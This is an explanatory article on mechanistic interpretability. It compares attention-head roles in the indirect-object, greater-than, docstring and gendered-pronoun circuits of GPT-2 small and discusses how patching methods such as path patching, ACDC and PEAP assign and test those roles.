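# What attention heads do in the greater-than, docstring and gendered-pronoun circuits

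## Head roles and the example set by indirect object identification

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still favour for its manageable size, has 144 of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks into procedures a person can follow. They often explain how a model performs a task by identifying the heads that matter and naming each one's role, such as finding a repeated name or copying the answer. These names are useful shorthand, but each is also a claim about cause and effect, and the evidence for these claims varies a good deal.

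### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one component writes there stays until another removes it.

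Each layer adds to the residual stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through an MLP. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The MLP processes each position separately, and only the heads move information between positions, so any task whose answer depends on an earlier word needs them.

At a given position, a head computes a query from the residual stream there. It also computes a key and a value from the stream at that position and at every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position receives, and the shares add up to 1. The head then averages the values according to those shares and writes the result into the stream at its own position. Leaving out a normalisation step, the output at position i is

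W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. Queries and keys enter only through A. They settle where the head attends, while the two matrices settle what it moves from there. Two heads can therefore attend to the same word and move quite different information, which is one reason why a picture of a head's attention does not establish its role.

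After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by its output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities.

Heads in later layers read what earlier heads wrote. Elhage and colleagues distinguish Q-, K- and V-composition by whether the earlier output reaches the later head through its query, key or value. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what it copies. In the notation below, head 9.1 is head 1 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from 0.

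### Circuits, roles and two standard heads

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for most of its behaviour on one task. The usual reference for the idea in language models is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). *GKnow* (2026), a study of how gender bias and factual gender mix inside models, still cites it when defining a circuit. Wang and colleagues used whole components as the basic parts of a circuit, where earlier work had used features, which are meaningful directions in a model's internal space. This coarser division makes it possible to describe a head's role, but doing so relies on the assumption that a head does one describable thing, at least on the prompts under study.

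Here, a head's role is a short description of what it reads, what it writes, and which later component uses its output. A head class is the set of heads in a circuit that share a role. A class is uniform if its members do the same job as far as tests show, and mixed if they differ in what they read, what they write, or which components they feed.

The simplest standard example is the previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one and writes that token's identity into the current position. This does little for the prediction by itself. Previous-token heads are best known for supplying this information to induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

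Consider the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which a model should continue with "ley". Counting each first name as a single token, the sequence is

Vernon | Durs | ley | and | Petunia | Durs

In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 3 ("ley") attends to position 2 and adds a record that "Durs" came before. In a later layer, an induction head at position 6, the second "Durs", forms a query that matches keys carrying this record. The key at position 3 carries it through K-composition with the previous-token head, so the induction head attends to "ley". The induction head's value and output matrices then copy "ley", which raises its logit. The record is needed because a head that searched for "Durs" itself would attend to position 2 and copy the wrong token.

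When the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the first token of the text and contribute nothing. The group also ran its model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right position.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, admit that even this role was vaguely defined in earlier work, which applied the name to a cluster of behaviours that tended to occur together. Their stricter definition requires the head to attend to the token after the earlier occurrence and to raise that token's logit. This covers what the head reads and writes, but not which later component uses its output. In the indirect object identification circuit, which later researchers took as their model, that component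 was an unexpected one.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, which occurs twice. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The researchers chose indirect object identification (IOI) partly because a short procedure solves it: list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Having such clear steps makes the task a good place to look for heads with clear roles.

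They found a circuit of 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What the heads do on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and signal a repeat |
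| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, pass on the signal and steer name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At the last token, attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Help to produce the answer once researchers disable the regular name movers |

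The classes form a chain that includes all three kinds of composition. Previous-token heads affect the keys of the induction heads. Induction and duplicate-token heads supply the values that S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) copy from the second "John" to the end of the sentence. S-inhibition heads affect the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

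The chain mostly carries information about position. The induction heads attend to the token after the first "John", which here is "went". The circuit uses their output as a pointer to the first "John" and as a sign that the name is a repeat, not to predict "went" as the answer. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 meet the standard conditions for induction heads on repeated random tokens, but on this task the next component uses their output differently. Wang and colleagues did not establish in detail how the pointer works.

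They did measure how much it matters. They replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with output from altered prompts, in which the position of the first "John", the identity of the repeated name, or both had changed. The model's logit difference, its score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, came out close to

2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where each signal counts as 1 when it is intact and −1 when it is inverted, and the name signal counts as 0 when a random name replaces the original. Position thus weighs more than twice as much as the name itself. With both signals inverted, the name movers attended to "John" and copied that instead. This is a detailed account of what a class of heads writes and of how the next class uses it, although the researchers say they do not understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

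The evidence is strongest for the role of the name movers. When Wang and colleagues passed name tokens through the value and output matrices of these heads, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The evidence for the duplicate-token heads is weaker. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also attend to earlier copies of a token in random text, but head 0.10 did not stand out on that test. The researchers also list checks they did not have time to run, including whether these heads copy position information.

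The seven classes do not include MLP layers because the study concentrated on heads. Disabling most MLP layers one at a time did little harm, but disabling all the layers after the first together made the average logit difference negative, so they contribute something that the account leaves out.

### Members that did not fit

The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to similar positions as ordinary name movers, but they lower the score of whatever name they attend to, including the correct one. Wang and colleagues guessed that this might hedge the model's predictions and so limit the penalty for confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, later described the two heads more generally as lowering the score of a token that the model already predicts. When 10.7 is disabled, the token it would have suppressed keeps a high score, and 11.10 often suppresses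 it instead.

Wang and colleagues disabled all three regular name movers, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up the loss. They classed eight of these as backup name movers, counting any head outside the other classes whose effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like regular name movers. Two others, 10.2 and 11.9, attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends mostly to the first "John" and copies it, while 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it. The eight heads all respond to damage elsewhere but differ in what they read and write, so almost a third of the circuit's heads belong to a mixed class.

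Some of the other classes are less tidy than they look in the table. Wang and colleagues call head 0.10 a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head because it spreads its attention over the words in between, and they call 5.8 and 5.9 fuzzy induction heads. Head 5.8 gives less than a tenth of its attention to the token that defines the role. Membership also changed during the work. An earlier version of *Interpretability in the Wild* listed 28 heads, again in seven classes.

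Even so, later work followed the IOI paper's example. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* (2025) bases its method on that paper's techniques, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a workflow shared by the IOI paper and several other studies. Three circuits from 2023 are similar enough to IOI in aim and method to compare their head roles.

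### Three circuits from 2023

The greater-than circuit concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a two-digit number above 32. The test works because the model's tokenizer splits a year like 1732 into "17" and "32", so the model predicts the last two digits separately. Hanna, Liu and Variengien published the circuit in May 2023 in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. Variengien also co-wrote the IOI paper.

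Heimersheim and Janiak published the docstring circuit in the same year. A docstring is the description a programmer writes beneath the first line of a Python function, often with one line for each argument. In an example from Conmy and colleagues, the function takes the arguments files, obj, state, size, shape and option, in that order. The docstring already covers state and size, and the model has to supply "shape". The model is a much smaller transformer than GPT-2 small, with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. It was trained on natural language and Python code.

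The gendered-pronoun circuit is also in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he". Mathwin and colleagues traced the circuit in 2023 using ACDC, a program by Conmy and colleagues that automates part of the search for a circuit. ACDC removes connections one by one and restores those whose removal changes the model's output by more than a set amount.

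The comparison is meant to show whether heads fall into roles as neatly on other tasks as most of them do on IOI, and whether the task determines this. There is already some reason to doubt that the task alone does. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) reports that a model with one layer and two heads, trained specifically on a symbolic version of IOI, solves it perfectly, so the task itself does not require 26 heads in seven classes. GPT-2 small learned to handle IOI sentences while learning to predict text of every kind, and its redundant and opposing heads may be due more to that training than to the task. The three later circuits differ in model and search method as well as task, so any of these could explain differences in how neatly their heads fall into classes.

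## How a role is assigned to a head and tested

Researchers usually identify head roles by working backwards from a model's output. Wang and colleagues first found the heads that directly affect the output of GPT-2 small, worked out what those heads do, and then searched for the heads they depend on. Some steps in this procedure show that a head matters and others show what it does, and assigning a role requires both kinds of evidence.

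### Choosing a contrast prompt and a metric

The main experiment is activation patching, which replaces a component's output on the task prompt with its output on a contrast prompt. The contrast prompt is a version of the task prompt changed to remove one piece of information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that process the landmark's identity, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence identifies components that process the language.

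Patching can find only heads that carry the information the contrast prompt removes. If a head writes the vector h on the task prompt and h′ on the contrast prompt, patching changes the residual stream by h′ − h. A head that responds only to what the two prompts share writes nearly the same vector on both, so patching it has almost no effect, however much the model depends on it. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss any component that only detects that the answer should be a country.

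Small changes in the wording of a contrast prompt can change what patching finds. If an IOI prompt begins "John and Mary" and has John as the giver, a contrast prompt that begins "Mary and John" and has Mary as the giver changes the answer but leaves it in second place. Patching with this prompt would understate the effect of the S-inhibition heads, which comes mostly from position. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using three unrelated names, which removes the repetition and keeps the grammar. The "01" prompts for greater-than and the "That person" prompts for gendered pronouns likewise limit in advance which heads patching can find.

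Some researchers instead replace a head's output with zeros or an average. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's usual output. For knockouts, which disable a component, they used the component's average output over prompts with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would still have contained the information that one name occurs twice.

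The researcher also needs a metric. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and each addition shifts the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. But on IOI the logit difference compares "Mary" with "John", so it misses any head that raises both equally, such as one that makes names in general more likely. It can also rise because a patch damages the model and lowers the wrong answer's logit, so it is worth checking the two logits separately.

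### Finding the heads that matter

To test a head, the researcher can run the model on the task prompt, replace that head's output with its output from the contrast prompt, and measure how far the metric falls. This is called noising, and it tests whether the model needs the head's information. Denoising inserts the head's output from the task prompt into a run on the contrast prompt, and tests whether that is enough to restore the right answer.

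The two directions can give opposite results. In the following invented example, heads A and B supply the information for an answer. One model needs both heads, and another needs only one of them. The logit difference is 4 when a model succeeds and 0 when it has no preference.

| Experiment (invented figures) | Model needs both heads | Either head is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Task prompt, no patch | 4 | 4 |
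| Task prompt, A from contrast prompt | 0 | 4 |
| Task prompt, A and B from contrast prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast prompt, no patch | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast prompt, A from task prompt | 0 | 4 |
| Contrast prompt, A and B from task prompt | 4 | 4 |

When a behavior depends on two heads, A and B, noising A alone reveals its role if the model needs both heads, but not if B can replace it. Denoising A alone reveals its role only in the second case, where either head is enough. The same holds for B, so a researcher who patches one head at a time, using only noising or only denoising, can miss both heads.

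Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these arrangements AND and OR gates, and add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes its own share. They note that most circuit searches use only noising, and so recover OR gates partially or not at all. They also ran ACDC on IOI in both directions and compared the result with the roles Wang and colleagues assigned. OR gates received connections almost exclusively from heads with the same role, while AND gates typically received them from heads with different roles. If this holds beyond IOI, heads that share a role are the ones a noising search is most likely to miss. However, the sorting is approximate, because an ADDER connection can be misclassified if one search keeps many more connections than the other.

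Real heads often replace each other only in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which other components compensated for about 70% of a lost contribution, so removing the original head would still have a visible effect. On IOI, though, the backup name movers compensated for nearly all of the loss.

Ordinary patching also mixes direct and indirect effects, because a change to one head reaches every later component. Path patching limits the change to chosen connections. Wang and colleagues changed only the direct paths from one head to a chosen target, counting paths through MLPs as direct but not paths through other heads, and recomputed everything after the target as normal. With the logits as the target, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching heads 10.7 or 11.10 sharply raised it. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path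 Patching* (2023) generalises the technique into a method for stating and testing which paths a behaviour depends on.

Path patching can distinguish a head that acts through another head from one that affects the output directly, but it doesn't explain what either head does. *The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of models trained in different languages, states that "On its own, path patching only identifies important heads."

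### From an important head to a role

The next step is to look at where the head attends. The name movers' average attention to the indirect object was 0.59, which led Wang and colleagues to guess that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. This guess still needed testing, because an attention pattern does not show what information a head moves.

The logit lens multiplies a head's output by the model's output matrix to show which tokens that output favours. Over 500 examples, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more its output favoured that name, with a correlation above 0.81. The separate test of copying through the value and output matrices also distinguished the two negative name movers from the three name movers, whereas attention patterns alone could have put all five in one class. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the result for the negative heads, the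 name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head.

The lens is only approximate, because GPT-2 small normalises the residual stream before applying the output matrix. More importantly, the lens describes a head's output only in terms of vocabulary tokens. This suits a head that writes directly to the prediction, but much of what the S-inhibition heads write is a position signal for later heads, which may not correspond to any token.

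For such heads, the researcher has to trace composition by patching the path from an earlier head into a later head's query, key or value. If performance drops, the earlier head works through whichever of the three was patched. Wang and colleagues found the four S-inhibition heads by patching paths into the name movers' queries. They did not run the same search on keys and values, because the name movers' values seemed simply to copy names and the indirect object comes so early in the sentence that its key probably holds little about the task. These reasons are sensible, but a test would be stronger evidence.

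The last part of a head's role is which later component uses its output, and researchers find this by tracing composition. Tracing does not show what information passes between the two. To find that out, researchers need further contrast prompts that change one property at a time. Wang and colleagues used this approach to separate the position signal from the name signal.

### Running the circuit alone, and the model without it

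Once the heads in a circuit have roles, the researcher can test the circuit as a whole. The usual test is to replace the output of everything outside the circuit with contrast or average output and measure the share of the model's performance that remains, called the recovery. The opposite test is to disable the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. If the model can still do the task, the circuit is incomplete.

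High recovery can mislead when a model contains heads that work against the right answer. A circuit that omits these heads and half of the helpful ones may appear to recover everything, which Heimersheim and Nanda call an unsolved problem. Measuring Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the circuit's whole probability distribution over next tokens with the model's, is a partial remedy. It counts any difference between the two as an error, even one that favors the right answer, but it also picks up differences unrelated to the task.

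High recovery doesn't show that a class is complete either. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits on IOI, greater-than and a grammatical agreement task, using three search methods and six circuit sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections. Circuits found by noising alone did about as well in isolation as circuits found by noising and denoising combined, but removing the combined circuits from the model did more damage. As the invented example shows, when either of two heads is enough, a circuit with only one of them works well by itself, and the model also works well without that circuit because it still has the other head.

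Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard. They required the circuit to behave like the full model no matter which heads were disabled in both, and to contain no irrelevant heads. Their circuit did better than a simpler one that also performed the task, but it failed the hardest of these tests.

All of these tests check which heads belong to the circuit, but not what role each head plays. Swapping the labels of two heads in a circuit would leave the recovery exactly the same. A recovery figure therefore supports a role only when combined with the evidence on what the head reads, writes and feeds.

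### Whole heads, positions and separate inputs

A researcher must also decide what counts as one unit. The simplest choice is a whole head, but patching a head at every position gives a single number, even if the head does one job at a comma and another at the end of the prompt. Wang and colleagues treated a head at each position as a separate unit, and their circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Splitting a head's input into query, key and value gives still finer units, which separate effects on where the head attends from effects on what it copies. Finer units require more experiments and make a head's role harder to summarize.

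Many automatic searches add up a connection's scores across positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two resulting errors, cancellation and overestimation. In cancellation, positive and negative scores offset each other. A connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0, so it ranks below connections that total 2 and 4. In overestimation, a connection with a small effect at many positions outranks one with a large effect at a single position. For example, scores of 1.5 and 1.5 total 3, while scores of 2 and 0 total only 2.

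To see how much the method of combining positions matters, they ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on IOI using different methods and measured how much the top of the list changed. As a control, they compared rankings that used the same method on different samples of the data.

| Part of the ranking | Changed through cancellation | Changed through overestimation | Changed in the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
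| Top 1% | 17.1% | 17.5% | 3.6–3.9% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 14.6% | 2.1–2.4% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 12.4% | 2.2–2.3% |

The errors are thus largest among the connections that a researcher would look at first.

Their own method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), builds on a shortcut that estimates the effect of patching a connection from component u to component v without running each patch:

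effect ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the task and contrast prompts, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of the metric M with respect to v's input. The formula works only when u and v are at the same position, so PEAP adds connections between positions, with separate ones for a head's query, key and value. To score one of these connections, it replaces only the corresponding query, key or value vector with the one from the contrast prompt, recalculates the head's output, and uses the gradient to estimate the effect on the metric. It then builds the circuit backwards from the final prediction, each time adding the highest-scoring connection into a component already in the circuit.

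On greater-than, PEAP circuits matched the performance of position-blind circuits with orders of magnitude fewer connections. That task is unusually convenient because all its prompts have the same number of tokens. For other tasks, Haklay and colleagues divided prompts into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" could both count as the subject. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet define and apply the labels. Its labels worked about as well as human ones when it was told which tokens mattered most to the model under study. Without that information, it put all four digits of the starting year in greater-than prompts into one span, and the smaller circuits performed worse.

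The spans have to come in the same order in every prompt, so the researchers split IOI into two datasets according to which name comes first. Their results are good evidence that merging positions distorts a search, but the researchers measured the size and performance of circuits and did not test whether the heads' roles were right.

### ACDC, an automatic search

ACDC automates the patching stage. Conmy and colleagues describe a procedure that works back from the output:

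1. Run the model on the contrast prompts and save what every component writes.
2. Begin with all the model's connections, and order the components from output to input.
3. At each component, take the incoming connections one at a time and replace what each carries with its contrast version.
4. If the metric moves by less than a threshold, delete the connection for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Go on to the next component, and stop after reaching the input.

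In symbols, with G for the full model, H for the connections that remain and D for KL divergence, ACDC deletes a connection e when

D(G ‖ H without e) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

ACDC deletes more connections when the threshold τ is higher, so the number of heads in the final circuit partly reflects the researcher's choice of τ. The total loss can exceed τ, because ACDC compares each deletion with the already reduced graph and many small losses can add up.

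The order of the search also matters. Suppose again that either A or B is enough. If ACDC tests A first, performance doesn't change, so it deletes A's connection. Removing B's connection as well would make performance collapse, so it keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. Conmy and colleagues search from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower, and report one case in which the order changed their results. Chen and colleagues compared repeated searches on IOI at 1,000 connections. Pairs of ACDC circuits found with noising alone differed by about 22 more connections, on average, than pairs found with noising and denoising combined.

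ACDC's results also depend on the replacement values. Conmy and colleagues tested it on two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms. It did poorly with values from contrast prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. A search that works on one task may therefore need different settings on another.

ACDC returns a set of connections but doesn't assign roles. On the greater-than task, it kept 68 of 32,000 connections, and the researcher still had to work out what each one carries. The published algorithm also merges positions, so a head that does different jobs at different places in the prompt appears only once.

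### Four checks for a head class

A reader can put four questions to any published head class, or to one of their own.

1. Does every important head have a role? Rank the heads by their effect when patched in both directions, and look for large effects among heads without a role. Heads that lower the right answer's score count as well.

2. Does each head have only one role? Patch it at each position separately, and trace its effect on later queries, keys and values. A head that passes on one kind of information at one position and another kind elsewhere needs two descriptions, even if its average effect looks simple.

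3. Are the members interchangeable? Disable them one at a time and then together. If the joint loss is much larger than the separate losses added up, they can cover for each other. That alone does not make the class uniform, as the backup name movers on IOI show, so compare what each member reads, writes and feeds as well. Members that each add their own share may also do the same job without any covering.

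4. Does the role hold on other text? Patching results apply only to the kinds of prompt the researcher used. Try the head on different sentences, or on random tokens where that makes sense, and check what it writes as well as where it attends. If it behaves differently there, the role describes what the head does on one task and should carry that limit in its name.

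## Greater-than: seven heads with one role

Hanna and colleagues gave the same role to all seven heads at the centre of the greater-than circuit. Each attends to the start year and writes it at the end of the prompt, where MLPs 8 to 11 use it to favour later years. This class is larger than any in the IOI circuit except the mixed class of backup name movers. The study was mainly about the MLPs, and its evidence on individual heads is uneven.

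### The task, the metric and the contrast prompts

Each prompt has the form "The war lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the century and YY the last two digits of the start year. The researchers varied the century from 11 to 17 and drew the noun from a list of 120 things that can last, such as a siege or a pilgrimage. They left out common years that GPT-2's tokenizer keeps whole. For example, 1700 is one token, so the token "17" is never followed by "00" in ordinary text. They also left out the first and last usable year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer. The start years therefore run from 02 to 98.

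A logit difference doesn't suit a task with dozens of right answers, so the researchers added up probabilities instead:

probability difference = (sum of p(y) over all y > YY) − (sum of p(y) over all y ≤ YY)

Here p(y) is the probability the model gives to the two-digit ending y. If a model gives 88% to years after the start year, 6% to the start year and earlier ones, and 6% to tokens that are not years, it scores 82%. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts, and its top prediction was always a valid year. Its probabilities drop off 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because wars and dynasties in its training data seldom lasted longer.

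A model can get a fairly high average score without using the start year. If it always answered 82, it would be right for the 80 start years from 02 to 81 and wrong for the 17 from 82 to 98, for an average of (80 − 17) / 97, or about 65%. A second metric, cutoff sharpness, measures the jump in probability across the start year, p(YY+1) − p(YY−1). The model that always answered 82 would average zero on this metric, while GPT-2 small scored 6.0%.

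For the contrast prompts, the researchers changed YY to 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A component that normally promotes years after the start year will then promote everything after 01, including many wrong answers. Since only YY changes, patching will miss a head that carries the century or one that signals that a number should come next.

The contrast is also stronger for later start years. The 01 prompt makes 89 wrong endings look right when the start year is 90, but only one when it is 02. Later start years therefore provide most of the evidence about which components matter.

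### The search from the logits back to the heads

The researchers treated every head and MLP in GPT-2 small as a candidate. They used path patching on a smaller set of 490 prompts, changed components only at the last position, and worked backwards:

1. They patched each component's direct path to the logits. MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 had the largest effects, along with head 9.1.
2. They patched paths into MLP 11, which turned out to depend mostly on the other three MLPs.
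3. They patched paths into MLP 10, covering both its direct route to the logits and its route through MLP 11. It depended mostly on MLPs 8 and 9.
4. They patched paths into MLP 9 and found that it depended on MLP 8 and head 9.1.
5. They patched paths into MLP 8, which depended on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

The search had to lead to attention heads, because only they can move the start year to the last position. Many of the seven heads also affected the logits directly, though less than the MLPs did, and the circuit includes those connections too.

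### Why all seven heads got the same role

The evidence for what the heads read comes from their attention patterns. Hanna and colleagues report that the heads in the circuit attend to the YY token at the last position.

The evidence for what the heads write comes from the logit lens. Hanna and colleagues plotted the results as a grid, with a row for each start year and a column for each possible end year. The heads' outputs form a diagonal line, which means that on a prompt with start year 41, the output favours the token "41". The researchers summarise the role on their poster as "Create logit spike at YY".

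The start year counts as a wrong answer, so a spike there would not help the model if it went straight into the prediction. The spike makes more sense as an input to the MLPs. The diagonal therefore does not explain head 9.1's direct effect on the logits.

The logit lens is approximate, so the researchers repeated their analysis of single neurons by patching direct paths to the logits. The patterns were essentially the same and differed only in size. They say their other logit-lens results, including those for heads, can be reproduced in this way.

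A third kind of evidence comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The researchers took 97 prompts, one for each start year, and plotted the output of head 7.10 along its two main directions. The points lay in order of year, increasing clockwise, and so did the points for the residual stream entering MLP 8. The points for head 7.8, which is not in the circuit, were not ordered by year. The model's embeddings of the year tokens are already partly ordered, with 02 to 09 in a separate cluster, so the heads only need to join the two groups and move the information to the end of the prompt.

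This evidence supports the role for the seven heads as a group, but the published figures show only a few of them. The caption for the attention patterns and logit-lens plots lists heads 7.11 and 8.10, neither of which is among the paper's seven. An appendix also describes 7.11 as a head that the original circuit did not include. Swapping the two head numbers gives 7.10 and 8.11, which are both among the seven, and the paper uses 7.10 as its example elsewhere. A labelling mistake is the most likely explanation, although the paper's text doesn't confirm it.

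| Head | How the search found it | Further evidence shown for this head |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 8.8 | Through MLP 8 | None individually |
| 7.10 | Through MLP 8 | PCA of its output and its attention to YY for each start year; also an attention pattern and logit lens, if the caption is wrong |
| 8.11 | Through MLP 8 | Attention pattern and logit lens, if the caption is wrong |
| 9.1 | Through the logits and MLP 9 | None individually |

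The evidence for five of the seven heads is therefore limited to the patching results and the researchers' general statement about the group. The same is true of 8.11 if the caption is right as printed.

### How the MLPs make the comparison

The heads write the start year at the last position, and Hanna and colleagues attribute the next step, identifying which years come after it, to the MLPs. They applied the logit lens to each MLP, then separately patched its direct path to the logits and its paths through later MLPs.

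| MLP | What its output favours | Loss when its direct path is patched | Loss when its paths through later MLPs are patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | The start year itself | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | Years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Roughly the first 50 years after it | Not given | None possible |

MLP 8 is more like the heads than like the other MLPs. Its output also has a diagonal pattern, and it works mainly through later layers. MLPs 9, 10 and 11 appear to do the comparison together, with MLP 11 also setting a rough limit on how long the event can last.

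The researchers then looked inside MLP 10, which has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the logits and can only make that pattern stronger or weaker. No single neuron can compute greater-than, because the right pattern changes shape from one start year to the next. In an invented example where the possible end years are 1, 2 and 3, the right pattern is (−1, +1, +1) for start year 1 and (−1, −1, +1) for start year 2. Two neurons can produce both patterns if one always adds (−1, −1, +1) and the other adds (0, +2, 0) only when the start year is 1.

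MLP 10 appears to work in a similar way on a larger scale. Patching most of its neurons individually had almost no effect. The fourth most important neuron always promotes later years, while the third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50. The ten most important neurons added together give a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 give a sharper one.

The researchers say they cannot conclusively explain how the MLPs use the heads' output. They leave open the possibility that the MLPs work as a lookup table, in which each start year retrieves a memorised set of later years.

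### Tests of the whole circuit

In the main test, most of the model received the 01 prompts, and the original prompts reached it only through the circuit's connections. This test is demanding because everything outside the circuit pushes towards the wrong answer. The probability difference was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the full model. Hanna and colleagues report a recovery of 89.5%, although dividing the two published scores gives 89.0%.

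When the researchers did the reverse and fed 01 prompts through the circuit and the original prompts through everything else, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones. The rest of the model therefore cannot make up for the loss of the circuit the way the backup heads on IOI did for the name movers.

A less expected result was that cutoff sharpness was higher for the circuit (8%) than for the full model (6.0%), so the jump at the start year was larger when most of the model had the wrong input. Components outside the circuit may normally soften the cutoff, which would make them comparable to the negative name movers on IOI, but the paper names no heads that work against the answer. The 01 prompts may also sharpen the cutoff in some other way.

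These tests treat the heads as a single group, which feeds the MLPs and the logits in the tested circuit. The results show that the group matters and that, together with the MLPs, it is nearly enough for the task, but not that heads 5.1 and 9.1 do the same job.

### Where the seven heads could differ

Head 9.1 is the clearest candidate for an exception. It was the only head among the most important direct contributors to the logits, and it feeds MLP 9, while the search found the other six through MLP 8. The difference is partly architectural, because a head in layer 9 comes too late to affect MLP 8. Its direct effect on the logits is stronger evidence of a different role. If a head's role includes which later components use its output, the description of 9.1 needs at least a qualification.

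The heads may also differ in how they find the start year. When Hanna and colleagues replaced the heads' values with those from the 01 prompts, the circuit stopped working entirely. Replacing the queries and keys lowered its performance by only 15%, which is the main reason they concentrated on the values, but that loss is still too large to ignore. Head 7.10's attention to the YY token varies with the start year and is rather low when the year is 01, so the contrast prompts change how strongly the head attends as well as the year it carries.

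The researchers found that different components influence the queries and the values, but they did not trace the queries further. Their study centred on MLPs, and they call the separate analysis of queries, keys and values "a complicated task best avoided". This limit was reasonable, but it means the study does not show how the heads pick out the start year, and they may not all do it the same way. For example, heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads on IOI, and an induction head would also attend to YY here because the last token repeats the century.

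There is also some doubt about what the heads write. The researchers removed the directions they had found with PCA, and performance changed little. They then erased the year from the heads' outputs with LEACE, a method that removes any information about a property that a linear classifier could read. The score fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%, but it should have fallen much further if the heads simply encoded the start year linearly.

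The MLPs are nonlinear, so they may use information about the year that a linear classifier cannot read. Or the model may have scored well without knowing the year, as the model that always answers 82 would. There is no evidence of this, but the paper reports only the probability difference for this experiment, not the cutoff sharpness, which would have helped to decide between the two explanations. The result doesn't conflict with the circuit's failure when its values came from the 01 prompts, because those prompts supply a false year, while LEACE only removes information.

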